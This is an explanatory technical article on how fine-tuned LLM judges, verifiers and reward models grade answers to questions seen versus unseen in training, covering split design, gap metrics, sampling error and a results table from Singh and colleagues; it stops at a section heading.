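# How Well Trained Judge Models Grade Answers to New Questions Compared with Questions Seen in Training

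## Trained judges and what they learn from

A judge is a language model that takes a question and one or more responses and returns a verdict, for instance that a solution is correct or that one answer is better than another. Researchers at first prompted large general-purpose models to do this. Many now use a trained judge, which is a smaller language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the task. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, give the usual reasons for the switch, which are that a small fine-tuned judge can match a larger prompted one and is less prone to common biases such as a preference for long answers. A judge's backbone is the model it was fine-tuned from. A generator is a model that wrote the responses being judged.

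Trained judges tend to grade answers less accurately when the questions were not in their training data.

### One problem and two responses

An example question is "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" Response A factors 72 as 2³ × 3², adds one to each exponent, and multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12. Response B factors 72 the same way but multiplies the exponents without adding one to each, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6. The known answer is 12.

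A judge like those of Singh and colleagues receives a prompt containing the question and both responses, including their reasoning, but not the known answer. Its instructions are to judge the responses on logical soundness and correctness and to ignore style, length and formatting. If both responses contain flawed reasoning, it should prefer the one that still reaches the correct final answer. It outputs either `{"verdict": "A"}` or `{"verdict": "B"}`, and some judges also write an explanation.

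Marking the verdict takes no human opinion. The experimenters had already compared each response's final answer with 12 and labelled A correct and B incorrect, so the verdict "A" earns the point. It is easy to make many such pairs by sampling responses to a question with a known answer and matching a right one with a wrong one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 350 such pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the label only records which response is right, a judge that had retained "12" from its training could reach the verdict by answer recall, without checking the reasoning in either response, and get the same score as a judge that had checked it.

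### Three forms of judge and their uses

The judge in the example is a pairwise judge, which compares two responses to one question. A verifier assesses whether a single solution is correct, usually by returning a probability. Given Response A alone, a good verifier might return 0.9. A reward model returns a score with no fixed scale, say 2.0 for Response A and 0.5 for Response B, so its scores are mainly useful for comparing responses. To test a reward model on pairs, researchers check whether the right response got the higher score.

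These types overlap. Tan and colleagues note that a reward model can serve as a verifier, and that one can treat a pairwise judge as a reward model that writes text.

Trained judges can score benchmarks by comparing the answers of competing models, which saves people from reading them all. They can also choose among sampled answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write many candidate solutions to each grade-school math problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest, a method now called best-of-k. However many candidates the model writes, the method helps only as far as the verifier can pick out the right one.

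The third use is supplying the reward when developers train another model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. A verifier or reward model grades each answer directly. A pairwise judge compares two answers at a time, so developers must convert its verdicts into a reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses each answer's average win rate against the others in its group. This takes more computation, because eight answers make 28 pairs. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored answers singly.

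### How developers train a judge

Each training example contains a question, one or two responses, and the correct verdict. A single-letter verdict gives the judge little to learn from, so developers often have a stronger model, the teacher, write explanations that lead up to the verdict or justify it.

Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher. They gave it each question and its two responses several times, then sorted the outputs by whether the final verdict matched the known one. For the divisor problem, a good output might point out that Response B didn't add one to the exponents and end in "A", while a bad one might praise B's brevity and end in "B". They kept an input only if GPT-4o had produced at least one output of each kind. Because the sorting depends only on the verdict, an output with a muddled explanation still counts as good if it ends in the right letter.

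Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, relied more heavily on their teacher. They collected 105,000 questions, drew answers from 11 language models, and had GPT-4 score a random pair of answers to each question and explain its scores. One example asks how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had produced two more. The answer "4" gets 10 points, and an answer that breaks off after a few words gets 1. Because GPT-4 supplied the verdicts as well as the explanations, its mistakes could pass directly into the training data. The judge also gives its scores before its reasons. This saves time, since a user can stop reading after the scores, but the judge cannot use the written reasons to decide the scores.

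Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the backbone to reproduce good outputs. Each training step raises the probability of the teacher's next word, given the question, the responses and the teacher's text so far. The training data includes no bad verdicts labelled as bad. JudgeLM was trained this way, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists five general-purpose judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters trained with SFT on a strong model's judgments or on human votes.

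Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a good and a bad output for the same input. It scores each output by how much more likely the output has become than it was under the starting model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give this score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. DPO raises the good output's score relative to the bad one's, which it can do by making the good output more likely, the bad one less likely, or both. In a pairwise judge, the outputs are explanations and verdicts, and the two solutions to the mathematics problem are part of the input.

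A reward model is usually made by adding a scoring head, a small linear layer that turns the backbone's internal representation of a question and response into one number. Training raises the modelled probability that the better response wins, without using a teacher or explanations. That probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 for the divisor responses, the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) gives Response A an 82% chance of winning, and training would push that towards 100%.

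Verifiers in the style of Cobbe and colleagues learn from single solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. *V-STaR* (2024) describes this method as training the model to predict that label and also to predict the words of the solution from the question. Predicting the words gives the model another way to absorb the training problems, since it is trained to write solutions to them.

Reinforcement learning has since replaced these methods for many judges. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call it the dominant approach. The judge writes its own explanation and verdict, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues trained their judges with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, so their results don't cover this newer method.

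### Why both orders count

Swapping the order of two responses changes the letter of the right verdict but not the mathematics, yet many judges pick a different response after the swap. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites flip rates of 25% to 50% across judge models. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models on JudgeBench and found rates between 31.5% and 50.4%. Random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the flips. On a sample of 100 pairs, running the same order again changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model.

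Singh and colleagues therefore report consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random, independently each time, scores 25% on average because it has a one-in-two chance of being right in each order. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0% because it gets every pair right in one order and wrong in the other. More generally, a judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

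Plain accuracy does not show how often a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. *JudgeSense* (2026) also shows every pair in both orders but counts each order as a separate item, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50%. For judges that must pick one response, plain accuracy over both orders equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate. A judge with 70% plain accuracy and a 40% flip rate therefore has a consistent accuracy of 50%.

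Tan and colleagues also run each pair in both orders and mark contradictory verdicts wrong, but they treat 50% as the score of random guessing, which is right only for a judge that guesses once per pair and sticks with the same response after the swap. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, about what JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version scored on their test, JudgeBench (25.14%). PandaLM, another early fine-tuned judge, scored 13.14%. A score that low suggests that the judge strongly favoured one position or called a lot of ties, since JudgeBench also marks a pair wrong if the judge calls it a tie both times.

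By the same arithmetic, some of the untrained backbones that Singh and colleagues used were barely better than a coin flip. The three models scored 28% to 41% on mathematics pairs before training. The two with reported scores on multiple-choice questions started at 26% to 39%.

### What a judge can meet again

Suppose a judge was trained on the divisor question with Responses A and B, and it later grades two new responses to that question from the same generator. The wording is new, but the question was in the training data, and so was the final answer, since any correct response has to end in 12. The layout may be familiar too, because a generator's solutions often resemble one another in style.

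New data can differ from the training data in the question, the answer, or the style of the response. If a judge was trained on a question about how many divisors a number has, and the answer was 12, then the same question about 96 is new but has the same answer. Asking about 100, which has nine divisors, changes both the question and the answer but keeps the method. Using a different generator to answer the original question keeps the problem but changes the style. A drop in accuracy on "new data" could come from any of these changes, so it matters what the experimenters held fixed.

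Style differences within a pair can also mislead a judge. If the right response came from one model and the wrong one from another, the judge could learn to tell the models apart instead of assessing the reasoning. Singh and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues before them, take both responses in a pair from the same model. Singh and colleagues also avoid training a judge on responses written by its own backbone, since models have particular difficulty judging their own output. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. Part of that drop came from the pairs themselves, since Claude's were somewhat harder for GPT-4o too.

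A judge model may have been exposed to a question in fine-tuning, when the backbone was trained to grade answers, or in pretraining, when the backbone first learned language from a much larger body of text. Researchers who build a judge know what they fine-tuned it on and can leave chosen questions out. They usually can't do either for pretraining. A well-known competition problem may well be in the pretraining text, perhaps with its solution, even if it was left out of fine-tuning.

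Pretraining exposure could matter a lot, because a model's ability to judge answers seems to track its ability to solve the problems. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve and judge the JudgeBench problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The match was looser within subjects. GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and the reverse held for code. A backbone that can already produce the answer 12, whether by working it out or from having read it, has an advantage that didn't come from judge training.

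Fine-tuning data can also make a test unreliable. The best model scored 97% on the mathematics and coding parts of RewardBench, an older test for reward models. Tan and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, since developers commonly train reward models on data that overlaps with those parts.

### Where new questions come from

Benchmarks go out of date. Singh and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition with new problems each year, where a judge trained on data from 2024 will have to grade answers to the 2025 problems. LiveBench, one of the sources for JudgeBench, releases new questions every month so that models can't have trained on them. A judge that grades well only on earlier questions would need retraining on freshly labelled data each time, which would remove much of the saving over human grading.

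Using a judge to provide the reward in training is the harder case. Developers can often do without a judge when a program can compare an answer with a known one, but they need one for requests that have no answer key. On those requests, the model in training keeps answering questions that nobody has graded. If the judge is wrong about one, nobody is in a position to notice, and training still pushes the model towards the answer the judge preferred.

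## How data are split into seen and unseen questions, and how the gap is computed

Researchers estimate how a judge will do on questions that nobody has graded by keeping some questions with known answers out of its training data and testing it on those. They also test it on questions from its training data, because a low score on the held-out questions might only mean that those questions are hard. A question counts as seen if it appeared in the judge's fine-tuning data, whatever responses came with it, and as unseen otherwise, even if it appeared in the backbone model's pretraining data.

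### Old and new questions, old and new responses

Responses can be old or new too, which gives four combinations.

| | Seen response | Unseen response |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen question** | The training records themselves. Tests how closely the judge fits its training data. | New responses to a training question. Tests whether the judge can grade fresh work on a familiar problem. |
| **Unseen question** | Cannot occur. | New responses to a new question. Tests whether the judge can grade work on a problem absent from its fine-tuning. |

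The lower left cell is empty because a judge that trained on a response also trained on the question it answers. For example, a judge trained on a worked solution to the divisor problem has also seen the divisor problem.

A judge could score highly on the training records by memorizing the verdicts, so a high score there shows very little. Singh and colleagues make the more useful comparison between the two cells on the right, where every response is new and only whether the question was seen in training differs. The responses in both cells come from the same generators. Comparing the training records with new questions would change both the question and the response.

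A test pair can be new even when the judge has seen both of its solutions in training. Suppose a generator writes 20 solutions to one problem and 8 are correct, which makes 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong solution. If experimenters train the judge on 80 of these pairs and test it on the other 16, it has almost certainly read every solution in the test pairs. To fill the upper right cell properly, they need test solutions that appear in no training pair.

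Experimenters can also make a test differ more from the training data by using responses from a new generator, for either seen or unseen questions, or by testing a new subject area. A new subject area, such as law for a judge trained on mathematics, always brings new questions, along with new vocabulary and kinds of mistake.

*Joint Multi-Domain Learning for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Saha, Foltz and colleagues, 2019) describes a common approach to grading short student answers, which is to train a separate classifier for each question. Such a classifier compares a student's answer with a reference answer and doesn't take the question as an input, so it cannot generalise to unseen questions. The paper says a system can generalise by learning one classifier for a whole subject. Saha and colleagues tested their own system on 87,000 graded answers from five subjects, splitting the answers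 to each question 80–20 between training and test. The test questions therefore also occur in training. This is a reasonable test for a course that sets the same questions every year, but it gives no evidence about how well the system grades answers to new ones.

### Why a random split of records fails

Saha and colleagues deliberately put the same questions in both the training and held-out sets. This overlap can easily happen by accident with a row split, which shuffles individual question-response records and holds out a fraction of them.

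Suppose each question has 10 records, one per response, and the experimenters hold out 20% of the records at random. A test record's question is unseen only if the other nine records for that question are also in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. In general, with *m* records per question and a held-out fraction *h*, the chance is about *h*^(*m* − 1). With 20% held out, it is 0.16% for five records per question, 4% for three, and 20% for two.

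Even with two responses per question, 80% of the test records contain questions seen in training. If a judge scores 65% on seen questions and 54% on unseen ones, its measured accuracy on this test will be about 62.8%. With 10 responses per question it will be 65%, and the experimenters may present that as accuracy on new data. A check for duplicate records won't catch the mistake, because no record is in both the training and test sets.

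### Splitting by question

A grouped split keeps all records of one question on the same side. The procedure for building both test sets is as follows.

1. Give each question an identifier and attach it to every record that contains the question. Differences in spacing, notation or surrounding instructions should not produce a second identifier.
2. Find near-duplicate questions. Delete all but one of each set, or give the whole set one identifier.
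3. Divide the identifiers at random into training questions and unseen questions. Each record goes wherever its question goes.
4. For a sample of the training questions, set some responses aside before making any pairs, or have the generators write new ones. Discard any that repeat a training response word for word, as can happen when a generator samples with little randomness.
5. Build the seen and unseen test sets in the same way, with the same generators, the same filters and a similar number of pairs per question.
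6. Check that no identifier in the unseen set occurs in training and that every identifier in the seen set does.

The second step requires a judgement about how similar two questions must be to be grouped together. Software can turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flag any two questions whose embeddings are closer than some threshold. "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" and the same question about 96 would have very close embeddings. A threshold lenient enough to group them means that unseen questions differ in kind from the training questions. Under a stricter threshold that separates them, a judge trained on the question about 72 may meet the one about 96, which has the same answer, as an unseen question. Both choices are defensible, but they will produce different gaps, so researchers should report the threshold.

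The third step is still needed after near-duplicates are removed. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads two solutions to a problem, explains its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Their mathematics problems came from a collection whose makers had already removed duplicates by embedding similarity. But the final mathematics data still had 3,634 records over 628 problems, or about 5.8 per problem, and the researchers held out 294 records for validation.

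Garg and colleagues do not state whether they chose those 294 records individually or by question. If they chose by question, the holdout contains about 51 unseen questions. If they chose records individually and the records were spread evenly, it covers roughly 240 questions, almost all of which also occur in training. The verifier's accuracy on the holdout rises as training goes on. This would be good evidence that it was learning to check solutions to new problems if the split was by question, but otherwise the rise could partly reflect growing familiarity with the 628 questions. Their other tests use problems from the AIME competition and don't rely on this holdout.

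### The same mistake in biology

Biologists ran into this problem with programs that predict whether two proteins interact. These programs learn from pairs of proteins labelled as interacting or not. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs into three classes by what the program had met in training:

- C1: both proteins occur in training pairs, though not together.
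- C2: only one of them does.
- C3: neither does.

Park and Marcotte ran seven prediction methods on yeast and human data and found significant differences between the classes. Random splits hardly tested C2 and C3, since more than 99% of the pairs in those test sets were C1. The researchers estimated that only 19.2% of the 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins are C1, while 49.2% are C2 and 31.6% are C3. A program could therefore do well on the usual test but badly on about four-fifths of the pairs biologists might ask about.

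A later paper, *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, lists the scores. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the human data, the method that did best under a random split scored 0.85 on both that split and C1, but 0.60 on C2 and 0.58 on C3. None of the seven methods scored above 0.59 on C3.

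Park and Marcotte attribute part of the difference to proteins that were more common in one kind of training pair than the other. If a protein appears mostly in interacting pairs, a program can predict "interacts" for every pair containing it and usually be right. On a second version of the data, built to suppress this imbalance, the same method's C1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.60, while its C3 score barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.57. Nearly all of the method's advantage on familiar proteins seems to have come from this shortcut.

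A verifier that grades single solutions could take a similar shortcut. If nine out of ten training solutions to a hard problem were wrong, the verifier could mark every new solution to that problem wrong without reading it and still be right most of the time. Pairing one right response with one wrong response prevents this, because the question alone doesn't favour either response, but it doesn't stop a model from recalling answers from training.

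Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, repeated the exercise with six deep-learning methods. Developers typically report accuracies of 95% to 99% for methods of this type. The researchers randomly shuffled the interactions in the training data while preserving each protein's expected number of partners. The shuffled pairs were biologically meaningless, yet accuracy on real test pairs fell only slightly. For one dataset, the researchers calculated that a program could expect 93.25% accuracy using only information about which proteins usually interact and guessing the rest.

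They then divided the proteins into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible, trained on pairs from one group and tested on pairs from the other. Accuracy fell to chance. Separating proteins this way is like removing near-duplicate questions, and it is hard to do completely. *Addendum*, a follow-up on the data-splitting program DataSAIL, compares DataSAIL's split with the one that Bernett and colleagues published as a leak-free benchmark. By its measure of similarity between the two sides, the published split scored 0.364 and DataSAIL's scored 0.047.

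There's no reason to expect a trained judge to fall to chance on unseen questions, since its backbone can already solve many of the problems. But Park and Marcotte's way of reporting results still applies. They recommend a separate score for each class, which means four scores for programs that match proteins with drugs, because the protein, the drug, both or neither may be new. A judge's records pair questions with responses in the same way, except that a seen response can't come with an unseen question.

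### Three ways to state the gap

Write *J* for the judge's accuracy and *B* for the accuracy of its backbone before judge training, each measured on new responses. Three figures describe the difference between the seen and unseen sets:

question gap = *J*(seen) − *J*(unseen)

adjusted question gap = [*J*(seen) − *J*(unseen)] − [*B*(seen) − *B*(unseen)]

retained share = [*J*(unseen) − *B*(unseen)] ÷ [*J*(seen) − *B*(seen)]

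A positive question gap means the judge is better at grading answers to seen questions. Singh and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so an 11-point drop on unseen questions is −11 in their paper and +11 here.

In the following invented example, the unseen questions happen to be harder.

| | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
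| Trained judge | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
| Gain from training | 25 points | 20 points | 5 points |

The question gap is 11 points. The backbone, which had no judge training on either set, also did 6 points worse on the unseen questions, so those 6 points probably reflect a difference in difficulty. Subtracting them leaves an adjusted question gap of 5 points, which is also the difference between the two gains, as shown in the bottom row. The retained share is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, which means the gain on unseen questions was 80% as large as the gain on seen ones.

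Differences like this occur in real data. One of Singh and colleagues' backbones scored 1.65 points higher on the seen set than on the unseen set before any judge training. The question gap can also understate how much more training helped on seen questions. If the backbone had scored 34% on seen questions and 40% on unseen ones, and the trained judge 60% on both, the question gap would be zero because the unseen set was easier to begin with. The adjusted gap would be 6 points, because training added 26 points on seen questions and 20 on unseen ones.

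The adjustment assumes that a difference in difficulty changes the backbone's score and the trained judge's score by the same number of points. It works badly when the backbone is close to guessing, because a backbone that guesses scores the same on easy and hard questions and the adjustment removes nothing. A more reliable design is to train two judges from the same backbone, one on each half of the questions, and test both on both halves. Every question is then seen for one judge and unseen for the other. Averaging the two judges' gaps between seen and unseen questions cancels the difference in difficulty between the halves, but this design requires training twice.

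A retained share of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of what the judge learned about checking solutions carries over to unseen questions. Training can teach a judge to answer in the required format and to stop favouring the first response, and both improvements help equally on seen and unseen questions. The share is also unstable when training produces only a small gain. If the gain was 2 points on seen questions and 1 point on unseen ones, the retained share is 50%, but an error of one point in the unseen gain would move it to 0% or 100%.

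### Sampling error when records share a question

Each test set in Singh and colleagues' study has 2,500 pairs. If every pair came from a different question and a judge's true accuracy was 60%, the standard error of its score would be about 1 percentage point.

Several pairs often share a question, however, and then their results tend to go together. A judge that can't follow the divisor problem will probably get several pairs from it wrong. The pairs therefore carry less information than the same number of pairs from separate questions. The usual correction is Leslie Kish's design effect from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, applies to model evaluation:

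design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of records per question and *r* is the correlation between results on two records of the same question. Sharing a question makes no difference when *r* is 0, and when *r* is 1 the judge gets either all of a question's records right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the design effect.

If there are 2,500 pairs, with five pairs per question and a within-question correlation of 0.3 (both illustrative values), the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the effective sample is 2,500 ÷ 2.2, or about 1,140 pairs. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample would be 500, the number of questions.

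The question gap compares two test sets, so it has sampling error from both. Its 95% margin is about ±2.7 points if all the pairs are treated as independent, but about ±4.0 points after allowing for pairs that share a question. A gap of 3 points could therefore easily be chance, even though the narrower margin would make it look like a real difference.

The correlation may also differ between the two sets. A judge that has memorized a question's answer is likely to be right on most pairs from that question, which would raise the correlation on seen questions. It's safer to estimate the error separately for each set than to assume the same *r* for both.

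Resampling by question gives a confidence interval for the gap without a formula. Each repetition draws questions at random with replacement from the seen set, as many as the set contains, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all the records of each drawn question, does the same for the unseen set, and computes the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole groups of records this way. For the adjusted gap and the retained share, each draw should keep the backbone's and the judge's results on a question together, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

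A simpler method is to average the results for each question and compute the standard error from those averages, as Miller recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Neither method accounts for random variation between training runs. Experimenters would have to train a second judge on the same data in a different order to see whether the gap changes.

The number of questions limits all of these methods. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Position* (2025) is stricter and advises against normal-approximation intervals, even those adjusted for grouped questions, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

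Garg and colleagues' holdout is close to that minimum if they split by question. Its 294 records would come from about 51 questions, and with a correlation of 0.3 between records from the same question, they would give about as much information as 120 independent records. If they split by row instead, the same number of records would cover many more questions and the margin of error would be narrower, but the result would measure the verifier's accuracy on questions it had already seen.

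## A controlled experiment on judges of mathematics and multiple-choice answers

Garg and colleagues do not state whether the verifier had seen their holdout questions in training. Singh and colleagues removed that doubt by testing each judge on new responses to both seen and unseen questions. Of the 30 judges they trained for this comparison, 29 scored higher on the seen questions. The average gap was 4.9 points for mathematics and 2.8 points for multiple-choice questions.

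### How they made the pairs

The mathematics questions come from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 olympiad-style problems with known answers. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, including the sciences, law, psychology and philosophy.

Nine open models each answered every question 20 times, with some randomness in 19 of the 20 responses. For mathematics, the researchers also used four versions of the prompt, so responses to the same problem differ in layout as well as content.

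The nine generators fall into a weaker group of four and a stronger group of five. On DeepScaleR, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the same groups were right 35% to 43% and 56% to 69% of the time. The weaker models are mostly older, so they represent last year's generators. A "strong response" here means one written by a strong generator. It can still be wrong, because every pair contains one right and one wrong response from the same generator.

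That pairing rule removes many questions. If a generator got a problem right all 20 times, or wrong all 20 times, it produced no mixed pair, and the problem was dropped for that generator. Depending on the generator, between 36% and 65% of problems remained on DeepScaleR, and between 34% and 79% on MMLU-Pro. Weak generators lost mostly hard questions, and strong ones mostly easy questions. The results therefore concern questions of middling difficulty for the model that wrote the answers. They give little information about problems that a generator never solves, which are probably the ones where people most want a reliable judge.

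Singh and colleagues also deleted any question that appeared only among the weak responses or only among the strong ones, so judges trained on weak responses learned from the same questions as judges trained on strong ones.

### How they trained and tested the judges

The three backbones were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters. The training data came from either three weak generators or three strong ones. For each backbone and kind of data, the researchers trained one judge with SFT, one with DPO, and one with both objectives at once (SFT+DPO).

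A mathematics judge was trained for three passes over 70,000 pairs. DeepScaleR has only about 40,000 problems, so the average training problem appeared in at least 1.75 pairs, or at least five times over the three passes. The MMLU-Pro experiment used 10,000 pairs, ten passes, and only two models, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

The table gives consistent accuracy in percent, with seen questions before the slash, unseen questions after it, and the question gap in brackets. Each judge's test responses come from the same group of generators as its training responses.

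| Backbone and responses | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepScaleR** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak | 32.44 / 30.79 (1.65) | 48.14 / 46.06 (2.08) | 43.95 / 39.41 (4.54) | 63.40 / 58.47 (4.93) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strong | 28.41 / 27.76 (0.65) | 46.41 / 42.21 (4.20) | 43.74 / 40.91 (2.83) | 65.15 / 59.27 (5.88) |
| Ministral-8B, weak | 33.87 / 33.81 (0.06) | 48.06 / 45.93 (2.13) | 61.04 / 56.41 (4.63) | 61.39 / 56.72 (4.67) |
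| Ministral-8B, strong | 28.72 / 29.14 (−0.42) | 43.31 / 43.90 (−0.59) | 64.69 / 59.15 (5.54) | 67.30 / 60.86 (6.44) |
| Mistral-24B, weak | 41.00 / 40.75 (0.25) | 52.18 / 47.49 (4.69) | 76.57 / 68.56 (8.01) | 76.90 / 71.41 (5.49) |
| Mistral-24B, strong | 37.69 / 38.03 (−0.34) | 50.07 / 47.70 (2.37) | 79.12 / 69.73 (9.39) | 81.31 / 71.14 (10.17) |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | |
| Ministral-8B, weak | 26.87 / 27.05 (−0.18) | 34.86 / 33.72 (1.14) | 47.24 / 44.54 (2.70) | 47.81 / 45.03 (2.78) |
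| Ministral-8B, strong | 27.14 / 25.74 (1.40) | 36.34 / 34.90 (1.44) | 48.98 / 45.82 (3.16) | 50.38 / 47.12 (3.26) |
| Mistral-24B, weak | 38.51 / 37.64 (0.87) | 45.14 / 43.81 (1.33) | 57.14 / 53.58 (3.56) | 57.53 / 53.92 (3.61) |
| Mistral-24B, strong | 37.17 / 36.25 (0.92) | 46.22 / 43.98 (2.24) | 59.20 / 55.81 (3.39) | 61.82 / 57.31 (4.51) |

The gap on DeepScaleR ranges from −0.6 to 10.2 points and is positive for 17 of the 18 judges. On MMLU-Pro, it is positive for all 12 judges and is at most 4.5 points.

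Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO on strong responses has the largest gap, scoring 10 points lower on new mathematics questions than on seen ones. Yet its 71.14% on new questions is the best score of any judge in the table on new questions with strong responses. It is also higher than either 8-billion-parameter backbone scored on *seen* questions after any kind of training. Choosing a judge for its small gap would favor Ministral-8B with SFT, which has no gap on strong responses but gets 43.90% of new questions right.

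### How much of the gap existed before training

The backbone scores make it possible to remove the part of the gap that judge training didn't cause. For the Mistral-24B judge just mentioned, there was nothing to remove. Its backbone did slightly worse on the seen questions, by 0.34 points, so the adjusted gap is a little larger than the raw one, at 10.5 points. The retained share is

(71.14 − 38.03) ÷ (81.31 − 37.69) = 33.11 ÷ 43.62 = 76%

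so the judge improved about three-quarters as much on new questions as on familiar ones.

For Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on weak responses, the same correction removes most of the gap. The judge has a gap of 2.08 points, but the backbone already had a gap of 1.65, which leaves 0.43. Similarly, Ministral-8B with SFT on the strong MMLU-Pro responses had a gap of 1.40 points before training and 1.44 after.

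The next table gives the adjusted gap in points and the retained share for all 30 judges.

| Backbone and responses | SFT | DPO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepScaleR** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak | 0.4 (97%) | 2.9 (75%) | 3.3 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strong | 3.6 (80%) | 2.2 (86%) | 5.2 (86%) |
| Ministral-8B, weak | 2.1 (85%) | 4.6 (83%) | 4.6 (83%) |
| Ministral-8B, strong | −0.2 (101%) | 6.0 (83%) | 6.9 (82%) |
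| Mistral-24B, weak | 4.4 (60%) | 7.8 (78%) | 5.2 (85%) |
| Mistral-24B, strong | 2.7 (78%) | 9.7 (77%) | 10.5 (76%) |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | |
| Ministral-8B, weak | 1.3 (83%) | 2.9 (86%) | 3.0 (86%) |
| Ministral-8B, strong | 0.0 (100%) | 1.8 (92%) | 1.9 (92%) |
| Mistral-24B, weak | 0.5 (93%) | 2.7 (86%) | 2.7 (86%) |
| Mistral-24B, strong | 1.3 (85%) | 2.5 (89%) | 3.6 (85%) |

On average, the adjustment lowers the mathematics gap only from 4.9 to 4.5 points. The MMLU-Pro gap falls proportionally more, from 2.8 to 2.0.

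These corrections are less reliable for the smaller models, because Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B score between 26% and 34% before training, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral-24B starts at 36% to 41%, so its adjusted gaps, which include the largest ones, are somewhat more reliable.

Across all 30 judges, the total gain on unseen questions is 84% of the total gain on seen ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on anything the judges learned about particular questions.

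### Whether SFT generalises best

Singh and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises best to new questions. They call this surprising, and it does go against a common view. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that SFT mainly improves a model's reasoning on tasks like those in its training data, and that models trained by reinforcement learning generalise better. That work concerns models that solve problems, not judges, and DPO isn't the kind of reinforcement learning it covers, but one might still have expected a larger drop from SFT.

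The conclusion is right in raw points, where SFT has the smallest gap in nine of the ten rows, all except Llama-3.1-8B on strong responses. But most of the judges also learned much less from SFT. A judge that learned nothing would have an adjusted gap of zero, so a small gap does not by itself show that a judge generalises well.

The advantage mostly disappears in the retained share, which accounts for this. On strong mathematics responses, Mistral-24B retains 78% of its gain with SFT, 77% with DPO and 76% with both. Llama-3.1-8B retains less with SFT (80%) than with either of the other two methods (86%). SFT is clearly better only for Ministral-8B, which retains 101% with SFT, 83% with DPO and 82% with both. Averaged over all ten rows, the shares are 86% for SFT, 83% for DPO and 85% for SFT+DPO.

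The SFT figures also vary more, from 60% to 101%, because each is calculated by dividing by a small gain. If all the pairs and the two models' results are treated as independent, the 60% for Mistral-24B on weak responses has a 95% margin of about 29 points either way, and the 76% for the same backbone with SFT+DPO on strong responses has a margin of about 7. So the data don't show that the three methods differ in how much of their benefit carries over.

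The training methods differ greatly in how much they help. On new mathematics questions with strong responses, SFT raised Mistral-24B from 38% to 48%, and SFT+DPO raised it to 71%. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain SFT's result, since the researchers tried four learning rates for SFT but took DPO's settings from earlier work. But DPO alone did worse than SFT on Llama-3.1-8B for both kinds of response, and only SFT+DPO worked well on that model.

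### Whether larger judges generalise worse

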